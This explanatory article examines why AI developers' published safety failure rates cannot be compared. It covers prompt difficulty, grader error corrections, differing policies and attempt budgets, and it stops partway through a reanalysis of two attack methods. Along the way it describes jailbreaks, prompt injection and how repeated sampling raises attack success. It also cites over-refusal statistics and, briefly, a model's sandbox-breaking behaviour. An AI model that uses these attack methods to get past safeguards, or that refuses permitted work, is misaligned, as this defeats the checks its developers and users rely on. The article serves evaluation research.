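# Comparing AI developers' failure rates when their tests differ in difficulty

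## What developers publish about their models' failures

Companies that build large language models test them for unsafe behaviour before release and publish some of the results, many of them as failure rates. A failure rate is the share of test cases in which a model gives a response that the test counts as unacceptable, such as detailed help with making an illegal drug or a message meant to bully a classmate. Each company writes its own test, and some tests are much harder than others. One company may use fairly ordinary harmful requests, while another may collect requests that its earlier models handled badly. Readers therefore can't tell from a high rate alone whether the model is less safe or the test is harder.

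OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) illustrates how much a test's difficulty can affect the failure rate. On a set of challenging prompts, the model scores 0.822 for harassment, where 1 would mean that every response was safe, so its failure rate is 17.8%. OpenAI also estimates that, on traffic like that of its real users, about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate the same harassment policy. The first rate is roughly 300 times the second.

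Much of the gap comes from what OpenAI counted. It drew the challenging prompts from real usage, but chose cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. For the lower figure, it took recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. Presumably most of those conversations had nothing to do with harassment, so GPT-5.5 had little opportunity to fail. The 17.8% is also a share of difficult test cases, while the 0.056% is a share of all conversation turns. The factor of 300 therefore does not measure how much harder the challenging prompts are, and dividing another company's test result by 300 would not give that company's failure rate in real use.

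The 0.056% estimate, or about 560 turns in every million, also doesn't measure the rate users encounter. It covers only the model's own behaviour, without OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects the rate in actual use to be lower. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### What goes into a rate

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, usually published at release. Anthropic publishes one with each new Claude model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the purpose as covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decisions about deployment. Google calls its shorter equivalent a model card.

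Every rate in such a document depends on a prompt set (the prompts or conversations that the developer runs) and a grader (the person or program that decides whether each response counts as a failure). Developers often publish the safe-response rate instead of the failure rate. The two add up to 100%, so they contain the same information, but the choice affects how the numbers look. Safe-response rates of 98.5% and 99.5% seem nearly identical, even though the corresponding failure rates are 1.5% and 0.5%, a threefold difference.

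Reported failure rates depend partly on the grader. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content on the challenging prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the score dropped because the grader had counted translations of hateful text as failures, although its policies allow them. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to see a wider variety of possible problems. In one case from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Responses of this kind counted against the model even when they discouraged drug use. A public health worker and a policy lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether such a response is a failure.

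Test cases vary in how hostile they are. Some are undisguised harmful requests. Others are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or tool output, to override the user's request. Because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, a low failure rate on one is weak evidence about the other. Developers usually call the failure rate on deliberate attacks an attack success rate, and it also depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

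A model that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero but would be useless, so developers also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses. On Anthropic's test of sensitive but legitimate questions, Fable 5.1 refused 0% through the API, the interface programmers use, and 0.34% on claude.ai, the consumer website.

Anthropic tests its models both alone and with some of their surrounding safeguards. In its API tests, it sends prompts to the model without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). In its claude.ai tests, the model also receives a near-final version of the website's system prompt, which includes safety instructions. Neither setup includes the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, such as probes that check conversations in real time and later monitoring and investigation.

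Those outer layers can change what a user receives without any change in the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When those safeguards block a request, an older Claude model answers in Fable's place. A test of the model without its safeguards would miss both the blocks and the substitute answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's early count of about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

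### Anthropic's rates depend on the configuration

Anthropic's main test of harmful requests uses single-turn prompts (one message and one reply) across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time on the API and 98.54% on claude.ai, so it failed 3.66% and 1.46% of the time. Fable 5.1, released in September, gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so it failed 5.33% and 0.47% of the time.

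So the order of the two models flips. On the API Fable 5.1 fails more often than Opus 5, and on claude.ai it fails about a third as often. Since Anthropic ran both on the same test for the Fable 5.1 card, a harder prompt set cannot be the reason. The system prompt accounts for an elevenfold drop in Fable 5.1's failures, and for well under a threefold drop in those of Opus 5. A business that builds its own product on the API and a person who chats on the website should care about different columns. (The system prompt has a price, though a small one here: it is also what took Fable 5.1's over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%.)

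The newer cards add few numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports in its executive summary that the model's single-turn harmless rate is slightly below Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw "some noticeable slippage" on the harmlessness measures for Fable 5.2, from November, but was not worried because he suspected that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong. That is one reader's suspicion, though it fits what Anthropic says about its own strict grading of Fable 5.1.

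Anthropic has published two different harmless rates on claude.ai for an older model, Claude Fable 5. The rate is 98.51% in the Opus 5 card of July 24 and 99.54% in the Fable 5.1 card of September 1, so the reported failure rate fell from 1.49% to 0.46% in under six weeks. Anthropic attributes differences of this sort to routine updates of its evaluations. Fable 5's API figure was 96.94% in both cards, so the change probably comes from the website configuration or how Anthropic ran that part of the test, not from the prompts. The change is much larger than the published margins of error, 0.14 and 0.07 percentage points, which presumably reflect chance variation within one run and not changes to the test between cards. A reader who compared Fable 5's rate in the July card with Fable 5.1's in the September card would see a large improvement between the models, but the September card alone shows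 no improvement on claude.ai.

Scores can also change when a test runs over several turns. For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, its policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. On child safety, Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100% of single-turn harmful requests, both on the API and on claude.ai. In multi-turn conversations, it behaved appropriately 86% of the time on the API and 99% on claude.ai. Each risk area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic tells readers not to compare multi-turn scores across areas. If scores from one developer's related tests aren't comparable, there is little reason to expect scores from two developers to be.

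### Google mostly publishes changes

Google instead reports its routine safety tests as changes from an earlier model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, the text safety result rose by 1.17 percentage points from Gemini 3.6 Flash, on a scale where lower is better, and the result for safety across several languages fell by 0.48 points. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card gives a decrease of 1.35 points in text safety from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of 0.10 points from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which Google labels "non-egregious". All of these results come from automated evaluations during development. Google keeps them separate from human evaluation and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

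Readers can learn very little about how safe a model is from a change in its failure rate unless they know the starting rate. If Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 1% of the time, the 1.17-point increase in 3.7 Flash more than doubled the failure rate, but if it failed 20% of the time, hardly anyone would notice the increase. If Google kept the test fixed, the published changes add up to a failure rate for 3.7 Flash 0.18 points below that of 3.5 Flash. They don't establish either model's actual rate, only that 3.5 Flash must have failed at least 1.35% of the cases for 3.6 Flash to improve by that much.

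Adding up the differences also requires each card to use the previous model as its baseline. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Mowshowitz also found many scores in the long report impossible to interpret. The claim that Google picked favourable baselines is his reading of its motives, but whatever the motive was, differences from two separate baselines do not form a series.

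Google publishes some absolute rates. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports the company's results on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing firm: an attack success rate of 0.7% for Argon, and none for Carbon, a later model for software engineering and security work. Because Gray Swan wrote the test, other developers can run it too, and Anthropic also reports results on an external indirect prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan's test covers only one kind of attack, however. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also includes separate evaluations of how much harmful activity the safeguards cover and how well they withstand attack.

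### Ranking the companies by these figures

The published failure rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can't show which company's models are safer, because they come from different kinds of prompts. GPT-5.5 fails 17.8% of the time on OpenAI's challenging prompts, more than three times Fable 5.1's rate of 5.33% on the API. But OpenAI selected those conversations for difficulty, while Anthropic used its standard prompts. The ranking reverses with OpenAI's traffic estimate, which puts GPT-5.5's failure rate at 0.056%. Even Fable 5.1's better figure of 0.47% is about eight times as high. That comparison is also unfair, because OpenAI's estimate covers ordinary traffic, most of it presumably innocent, while Anthropic's figure comes from a list made up entirely of harmful requests.

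The figures also cover different subjects. The OpenAI figures are for harassment, which was GPT-5.5's weakest category. The same model failed 0.7% of the challenging prompts about nonviolent illicit behaviour. Anthropic's headline rate pools 16 policy areas. A simple average of OpenAI's nine categories is about 8.2%, but it isn't comparable with Anthropic's rate because the two companies categorise harms differently and write different policies for each. Google can't be included in either ranking because its routine results don't give absolute failure rates.

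Comparisons within a single table, where one developer ran several of its models on the same prompts with the same grader, deserve more trust. Examples include Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 gives more undesirable answers on the API than Opus 5, and OpenAI's finding that harassment failures on its challenging set fell from 29.4% with GPT-5.1 to 17.8% with GPT-5.5. Even these comparisons hold only for the prompts tested, and only if the grading is consistent across models.

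### Why the tests keep getting harder

Developers change their tests, despite the confusion this causes, mainly because of saturation. Once nearly every model passes nearly every case, a test can no longer separate a better model from a worse one. If two models fail 0.1% and 0.2% of a test's 1,000 prompts, one has failed once and the other twice, and a single doubtful grading decision could erase the difference. So few failures also give the developer almost nothing to study and fix.

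OpenAI says it introduced the challenging prompts because its older standard tests had become "relatively saturated". Before launching GPT-5.4, it also replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one in which the simulated attacker adapts over several turns. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 also scored near the maximum on the company's harmful-request test, reaching 99.78% according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 announced "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards.

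Harder tests fill up as well. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, three successive models scored a perfect 1.000 for extremism before GPT-5.5 dropped to 0.925.

When a developer replaces a test, its new results are no longer directly comparable with its old ones. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.22% of Anthropic's harmful requests and Opus 5 failed on 3.66% on the API, but Anthropic made routine updates to the evaluations between the two system cards. The published numbers therefore don't show how much of the roughly seventeenfold increase, if any, is due to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their own results comparable by rerunning older models on the new test, but neither can run a competitor's private test. New cases can also distort a comparison if the developer picks them because one particular model failed them.

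The table below lists the main figures and the test conditions for each. It converts safe-response rates into failure rates, and a dash means the figure comes without that detail. The last row is an outside attack on Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none of the tasks.

| Figure | Failure rate | Source of prompts | Turns | Grader | Safeguards around the model | Attempts |
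|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, harassment, challenging prompts | 17.8% | Real usage, built around earlier models' poor responses | Conversations | – | – (offline test) | – |
| GPT-5.5, harassment, representative prompts | About 0.056% of turns | Recent GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic | Final reply in a conversation | Automated | Off | One new reply |
| Claude Opus 5, harmful requests | 3.66% API; 1.46% claude.ai | Anthropic's own set, 16 policy areas | Single | – | Off; system prompt on claude.ai only | – |
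| Claude Fable 5.1, harmful requests | 5.33% API; 0.47% claude.ai | Anthropic's own set, 16 policy areas | Single | Deliberately strict | Off; system prompt on claude.ai only | – |
| Claude Opus 5, child safety | 14% API; 1% claude.ai | Scenarios by Anthropic's policy experts | Multiple | Rubric for the risk area | Off; system prompt on claude.ai only | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, text safety | 1.17 points above Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's internal set | – | Automated | – | – |
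| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, prompt injection | 0.7% and 0% | Gray Swan's benchmark | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5, cybersecurity attack tasks | 0% | Anthropic's example tasks | – | – | On | 150 per task |

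## What a failure rate estimates and when two rates can be compared

A failure rate records how often a model failed on one list of prompts, but readers use it to judge how the model behaves in general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when two such rates can support the claim that one system is safer than another. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, write about attack success rates and use jailbreaks as their main example, but they say their reasoning also applies to other tests of AI systems.

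They begin with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment because of them also assumes that other patients would respond in the same way. Anyone who calls the new treatment better has decided that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost.

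Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Some patients die in the third year, so the new treatment would show higher survival even if it were no more effective. A larger trial would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. The authors doubt that any reasonable medical study would do this, but they find the same mistake in well-known comparisons of attack success rates.

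### The quantity behind the rate

Statisticians call the quantity they want to learn about the estimand, and the number they get from their data the estimate. In the trial, the estimand is three-year survival among all the patients who might take the treatment. For a failure rate, three choices determine the estimand:

- The success criteria define which responses count as failures of the model (the "success" is the attacker's). They are the verdicts that an ideal expert would give, and the grader is a stand-in for that expert.
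- The goal distribution defines which harmful requests matter and how common each one is. The prompt set is a stand-in for it.
- The test conditions cover the attacker's resources and information and the set-up of the system, including whether it has a system prompt. They also have to settle whether the attacker gets one try or many, which can change the rate enormously.

A failure rate estimates the probability that a system fails, by the test's criteria and under its conditions, on a random request from the test's distribution. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rates on the API and on claude.ai estimate different quantities because the test conditions differ, and neither is the model's "real" failure rate.

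Anyone who ranks two models by their failure rates relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The success criteria, goal distribution and test conditions determine an estimand for each model.
2. The two estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would reflect a difference in safety.
3. Each measured rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.
4. The gap between the measured rates is too large for chance to explain.

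It follows that the model with the lower rate is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison, which they call conceptual coherence (premise 2) and measurement validity (premise 3). Margins of error and significance tests are relevant only to premise 4.

A difference in difficulty breaks premise 2. An appendix to the paper discusses this problem for comparisons of one model's rates across risk areas, where the test may be much easier for adult content than for hate. The same reasoning applies to comparisons of two developers. OpenAI's challenging prompts and Anthropic's standard harmful requests come from different goal distributions, so the two failure rates would have different estimands even if both companies measured them perfectly.

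Failure rates measured on different prompt distributions can still be worth comparing. If each company's prompts match the harmful requests its users actually send, the rates estimate how often each system fails in use, and a regulator might reasonably want to compare them. But the company with the lower rate might just have users who send milder requests, so the comparison would reflect harm in practice rather than how well each model resists the same request.

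Which premise is wrong depends on what the developer says it is measuring. If OpenAI had presented its challenging prompts as typical harmful requests, they would have been a poor sample of the intended distribution. The error would then be in premise 3, and the ranking would be just as unreliable.

### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

Some prompts in safety tests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. There are ten prompts for each of 16 types of violation, which are based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even without a jailbreak, the tested models' failure rates ranged from 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) to 52% (Vicuna 7B). In a few categories, including adult content, rates reached 80% to 94%.

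The adult content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not break the companies' policies on any reasonable reading, so failure rates that high do not necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked all ten prompts about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Compliance would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as generate campaign materials, and don't name a campaign. A model can say yes, or ask for details, without producing anything the policy forbids. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. Chu and colleagues had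 reported attack success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

A model that refuses the clear violation and answers the other nine prompts has a failure rate of 90% on a test that counts every answer as a failure. The correct figure is 70% if the borderline answers are violations and zero if they aren't. The authors made these judgments themselves, and they counted only this one category, so the figures don't show how many of the other 150 prompts are sound.

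Bad prompts also distort comparisons of difficulty. If a prompt's difficulty is how likely models are to fail it, and the test counts answering as failing, a harmless question that every model answers looks like the hardest prompt in the set. A model that refuses to discuss dating apps gets credit for safety when it has only over-refused.

### How grader errors change the rate

Even with a perfect prompt set, a human or automated grader has to judge the responses, and it can make mistakes. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it marks as failures.

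Call the share of responses that really are failures the true rate. The grader's marks then come from two groups of responses. Real failures contribute TPR × true rate. Acceptable responses make up the remaining 1 − true rate, and they contribute FPR × (1 − true rate). Adding the two gives the failure rate that the developer can expect to measure:

expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

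The formula assumes one response per prompt and that the grader's error rates are the same throughout the prompt set. The expected rate matches the true rate only if the grader is perfect or its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally unsafe, each with a true rate of 0.5. The grader is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the systems score 0.46 and 0.60. Those numbers imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for system A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for system B. The calculation for A is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. With 1,000 responses from each system, the counts look like this:

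| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 500 |
| Real failures that the grader marks | 380 | 450 |
| Acceptable responses that the grader marks | 80 | 150 |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |
| Grader's mistakes | 200 | 200 |

The grader makes 200 mistakes on each system, but most of its mistakes on A are missed failures and most on B are false alarms. This difference makes B look 14 points worse than A for reasons unrelated to safety. Readers couldn't detect the problem if a developer published only its grader's overall accuracy.

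If the grader's error rates are the same for both systems, the expected gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a real difference of 10 points shows up as 6 points on average. The gap shrinks, but the order stays right as long as the grader is more likely to mark a real failure as a failure than an acceptable response.

When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a model's true failure rate is 1% and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected measured rate is about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the responses the grader marks as failures are then acceptable. Most rates in recent system cards are low enough for this to matter.

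### Errors that differ between models

Graders make different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which both graders often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful. This rarely happened with other models. In the same study, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based grader, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT grader, with rates of 64% and 36%.

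OpenAI (2025) had a similar problem when it ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's models. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did as well as OpenAI's o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

In one system card, OpenAI's grader marked permitted translations as failures, which raised GPT-5.5's failure rate for hateful content to 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If GPT-5.5's true rate was also 5.7% and the grader caught every real failure, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 8%, because 5.7% + 8% × 94.3% is roughly 13.2%. OpenAI explained the score in a note but did not publish a corrected one, so the true rate is unknown. GPT-5.5 may simply have carried out more of the translations than GPT-5.4 Thinking did.

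Both models faced the same prompts, and OpenAI applied the same policy to both, so premise 2 held, but premise 3 did not. Readers therefore can't fully trust even a comparison within one developer's table unless they know something about the grader.

### How accurate jailbreak graders are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders that appear repeatedly in jailbreak research with human judgments on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 pairs of harmful questions and responses from four models under five types of attack. Three people labelled each pair. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight types of attack, and people labelled 73 of the responses as successful jailbreaks. This second dataset leaves out plain refusals, so its responses are harder to judge.

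Five of the graders prompt a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only the grading method varied. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own classifier. JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both datasets. On JailbreakQR it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5%, and HarmBench reached 88.3%. JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

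Mu's percentages for JailMeter-Eva let us calculate the failure rates that two of the graders would have reported. The human labels give a rate of 22.1% (73 out of 330). JADES correctly flagged 67 of the 73 and wrongly flagged 10 others, for a rate of 23.3%. JailbreakBench correctly flagged 55 and wrongly flagged 30, for a rate of 25.8%.

JailbreakBench got 48 of the 330 verdicts wrong, but its overall failure rate was less than 4 points too high because 18 missed failures offset most of the 30 false alarms. A safer model would produce fewer failures to miss, leaving little to offset the false alarms. JailbreakBench's false positive rate here was about 12%, so a model that never actually failed would still get a failure rate of about 12% on similar responses.

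Even JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8% on JailbreakQR, which does include refusals. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 5.8% of the time, which is higher than either of Fable 5.1's published rates for harmful requests. Anthropic's grader must therefore have a lower false positive rate on Anthropic's own prompts. This is plausible, since responses to undisguised requests are probably easier to judge than responses to jailbreaks, but readers have to infer the lower rate.

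The study is limited to two English datasets, each from a team that also built one of the six graders, so each dataset may reflect its team's idea of what counts as a jailbreak. The team that built JADES also created JailbreakQR, though JADES did best on the other team's data too. Agreement among the three human annotators was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some of the graders' apparent mistakes may be cases on which people disagree.

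Other studies have found graders that do much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a dedicated classifier with three general-purpose language models on 596 human-labelled responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it marked as harmful were harmless. The language models raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. For every 100 real failures, the classifier would report about 117 and the weakest language model about 7.

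*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), the most pessimistic study, draws on 6,642 human labels and reports that graders are on average barely better than chance. When the requests were direct, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Mu found that the same classifier was 88.3% accurate.

Most of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. They asked people to label only responses that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, and for this analysis they balanced the real failures and the false alarms. This excluded the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. Coin-flip accuracy therefore describes graders fairly on disputed cases but greatly understates their accuracy on a whole test. The more important finding for comparisons is that accuracy depends on which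 model wrote the response, which is consistent with the earlier examples.

### Correcting for the grader

A developer that knows its grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders and estimates their error rates from a labelled sample. For the two equally unsafe systems in the example, the correction gives the correct rate for both: (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for B.

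Estimating the error rates on one model and using them for all saves labelling costs, but it can be worse than no correction. With A's error rates, B's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 73%, and the false gap between the two systems grows from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same effect in real data, though with exam questions instead of safety tests. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. People have to check a sample of each model's responses to find out whether a shared correction is safe.

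### When the same answer is a failure at one company only

A grader's judgment can only be right or wrong relative to a policy, and every developer writes its own policy. OpenAI's challenging-prompt scores record whether a response is disallowed "under the relevant OpenAI policy". If another company forbade the translations of hateful text that OpenAI permits, the same reply would count as a failure under its policy.

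Suppose two such companies test the same model on the same 1,000 prompts. Ten replies break both companies' rules, and another 40 are translations that only one company forbids. Even with perfect graders, that company reports a failure rate of 5% and the other reports 1%. Both rates are correct, but the companies have different success criteria and therefore different estimands, which breaks premise 2.

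A company's policy can also change. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues published their prompts, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to judge the prompts against an old version.

Some evidence suggests that models from different developers follow different priorities. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that force a choice between principles in model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made distinctly different choices. The researchers also found thousands of cases in which the specification contradicted itself or was open to interpretation, so even one company's rules may not settle whether a response is a failure. But because the study looked at how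 models behave, it doesn't show how often two companies' policies would disagree about the same answer, or how much of the gap between two system cards comes from policy.

A common policy also has to be a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Every developer could apply it exactly, but the results would have nothing to do with safety. A more realistic concern is that tests commonly use refusal as the criterion for a safe response, a practice researchers increasingly question.

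### Whether the conditions are too strict

One could object that hardly any useful comparison would meet these conditions. All graders make mistakes, and no prompt set matches its intended distribution exactly. Businesses still have to choose a model, and they may prefer flawed evidence to none.

The objection has a good answer for grader errors, because validity is a matter of degree. Suppose two models have measured failure rates of 5% and 20% on the same prompts. The developer doesn't know the grader's exact error rates but is confident that, for each model, the true positive rate is between 80% and 100% and the false positive rate is between 0% and 4%. The corrected failure rate is then between 1% and 6.3% for the first model and between 16.7% and 25% for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the second model has the higher failure rate even if the grader's error rates differ between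 the models within those bounds. If the second model's measured rate were 7%, its corrected range would be 3.1% to 8.8%, which overlaps the first model's, so the order would be uncertain.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical method based on the same idea. The method combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic ones. It uses the human labels to set plausible ranges for the grader's TPR and FPR, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. In the paper's tests, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped responses by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, as they usually are.

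Experience with real models also suggests that large differences can be detected even when measurement is imperfect. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) scored models from both companies with one automated auditor. They call the absolute scores "not meaningful" because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Yet they say clear differences between models generally matched differences they could see in the conversations. This is their own impression, but it is what one would expect when the gaps are large and every model is tested by the same auditor.

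Conceptual coherence also does not require identical tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a good test needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts in English and French. Even two scores from the same test can be incomparable. If a developer has trained its newer model on the test's questions, the new score no longer measures what the old one did.

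The objection is weaker where the prompts differ in difficulty. A labelled sample can put limits on a grader's errors, but nothing in the system cards limits how much harder one private prompt set is than another. To rank GPT-5.5 against Fable 5.1, a reader would need to know roughly how Fable 5.1 would do on OpenAI's prompts or how GPT-5.5 would do on Anthropic's, and neither company's card shows either. The resulting error systematically makes the developer with the easiest test look safest, so a buyer who relies on this flawed evidence could do worse than one who ignores it.

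## How the number of attempts changes the rate

Two developers could use the same prompts and grader and still set tests of very different difficulty if one allows the attacker one try per prompt and the other allows 100. The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets before the tester counts the model as having resisted the attack. It matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal the first time may get a harmful answer the tenth time.

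Suppose a model fails a particular prompt with probability p on every try, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on the next. The model holds on one try with probability 1 − p and on all k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that it fails at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails a prompt 1% of the time, its chance of failing at least once is 14% in 15 tries, about 60% in 90 tries, and 98% in 392 tries, even though it is equally safe on each try.

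In practice, attempts often aren't independent. If a developer sets the model to pick the most likely word every time, 100 identical prompts produce nearly the same reply, so the extra attempts add little. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In a real product, the company may suspend the account long before the hundredth attempt.

### Why a one-attempt rate can't be converted

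A reader can use a published one-attempt rate as p in the formula to calculate the rate for any number of attempts only if the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt. The table shows three imaginary models that all fail 5% of the time on the first try.

| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 2 tries | 15 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every prompt 5% of the time | 5% | 9.8% | 53.7% | 99.4% |
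| Fails half the prompts 10% of the time and never fails the rest | 5% | 9.5% | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Always fails 5% of the prompts and never fails the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. If attempts are independent, a model with a one-attempt rate of 5% must have a 15-attempt rate between 5% and 53.7%, and the one-attempt rate does not indicate where in that range it falls.

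More attempts can also reverse a ranking. On one try, a model that always fails 8% of the prompts and never fails the others looks worse than the model in the top row, by 8% to 5%. With two tries it looks better, because its rate is still 8% while the other model's has risen above that. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one method of attacking GPT-4.1 mini had a lower success rate than another on one try but a higher rate by 15 tries.

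The spread of failures across prompts can change even when the average failure rate doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model, and repeated this under dozens of settings. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The one-attempt failure rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Raising the temperature made the model less likely to fail on many prompts. But on others, the chance of failure rose from practically zero to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 tries.

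### The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues also reanalysed a published comparison of two attack methods on the same Llama model. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. To get the 0.89 rate, they collected 392 responses to each prompt, had a scoring model pick one, and counted a success if the grader judged that response harmful. To get the 0.31 rate, they generated a single response to each prompt.

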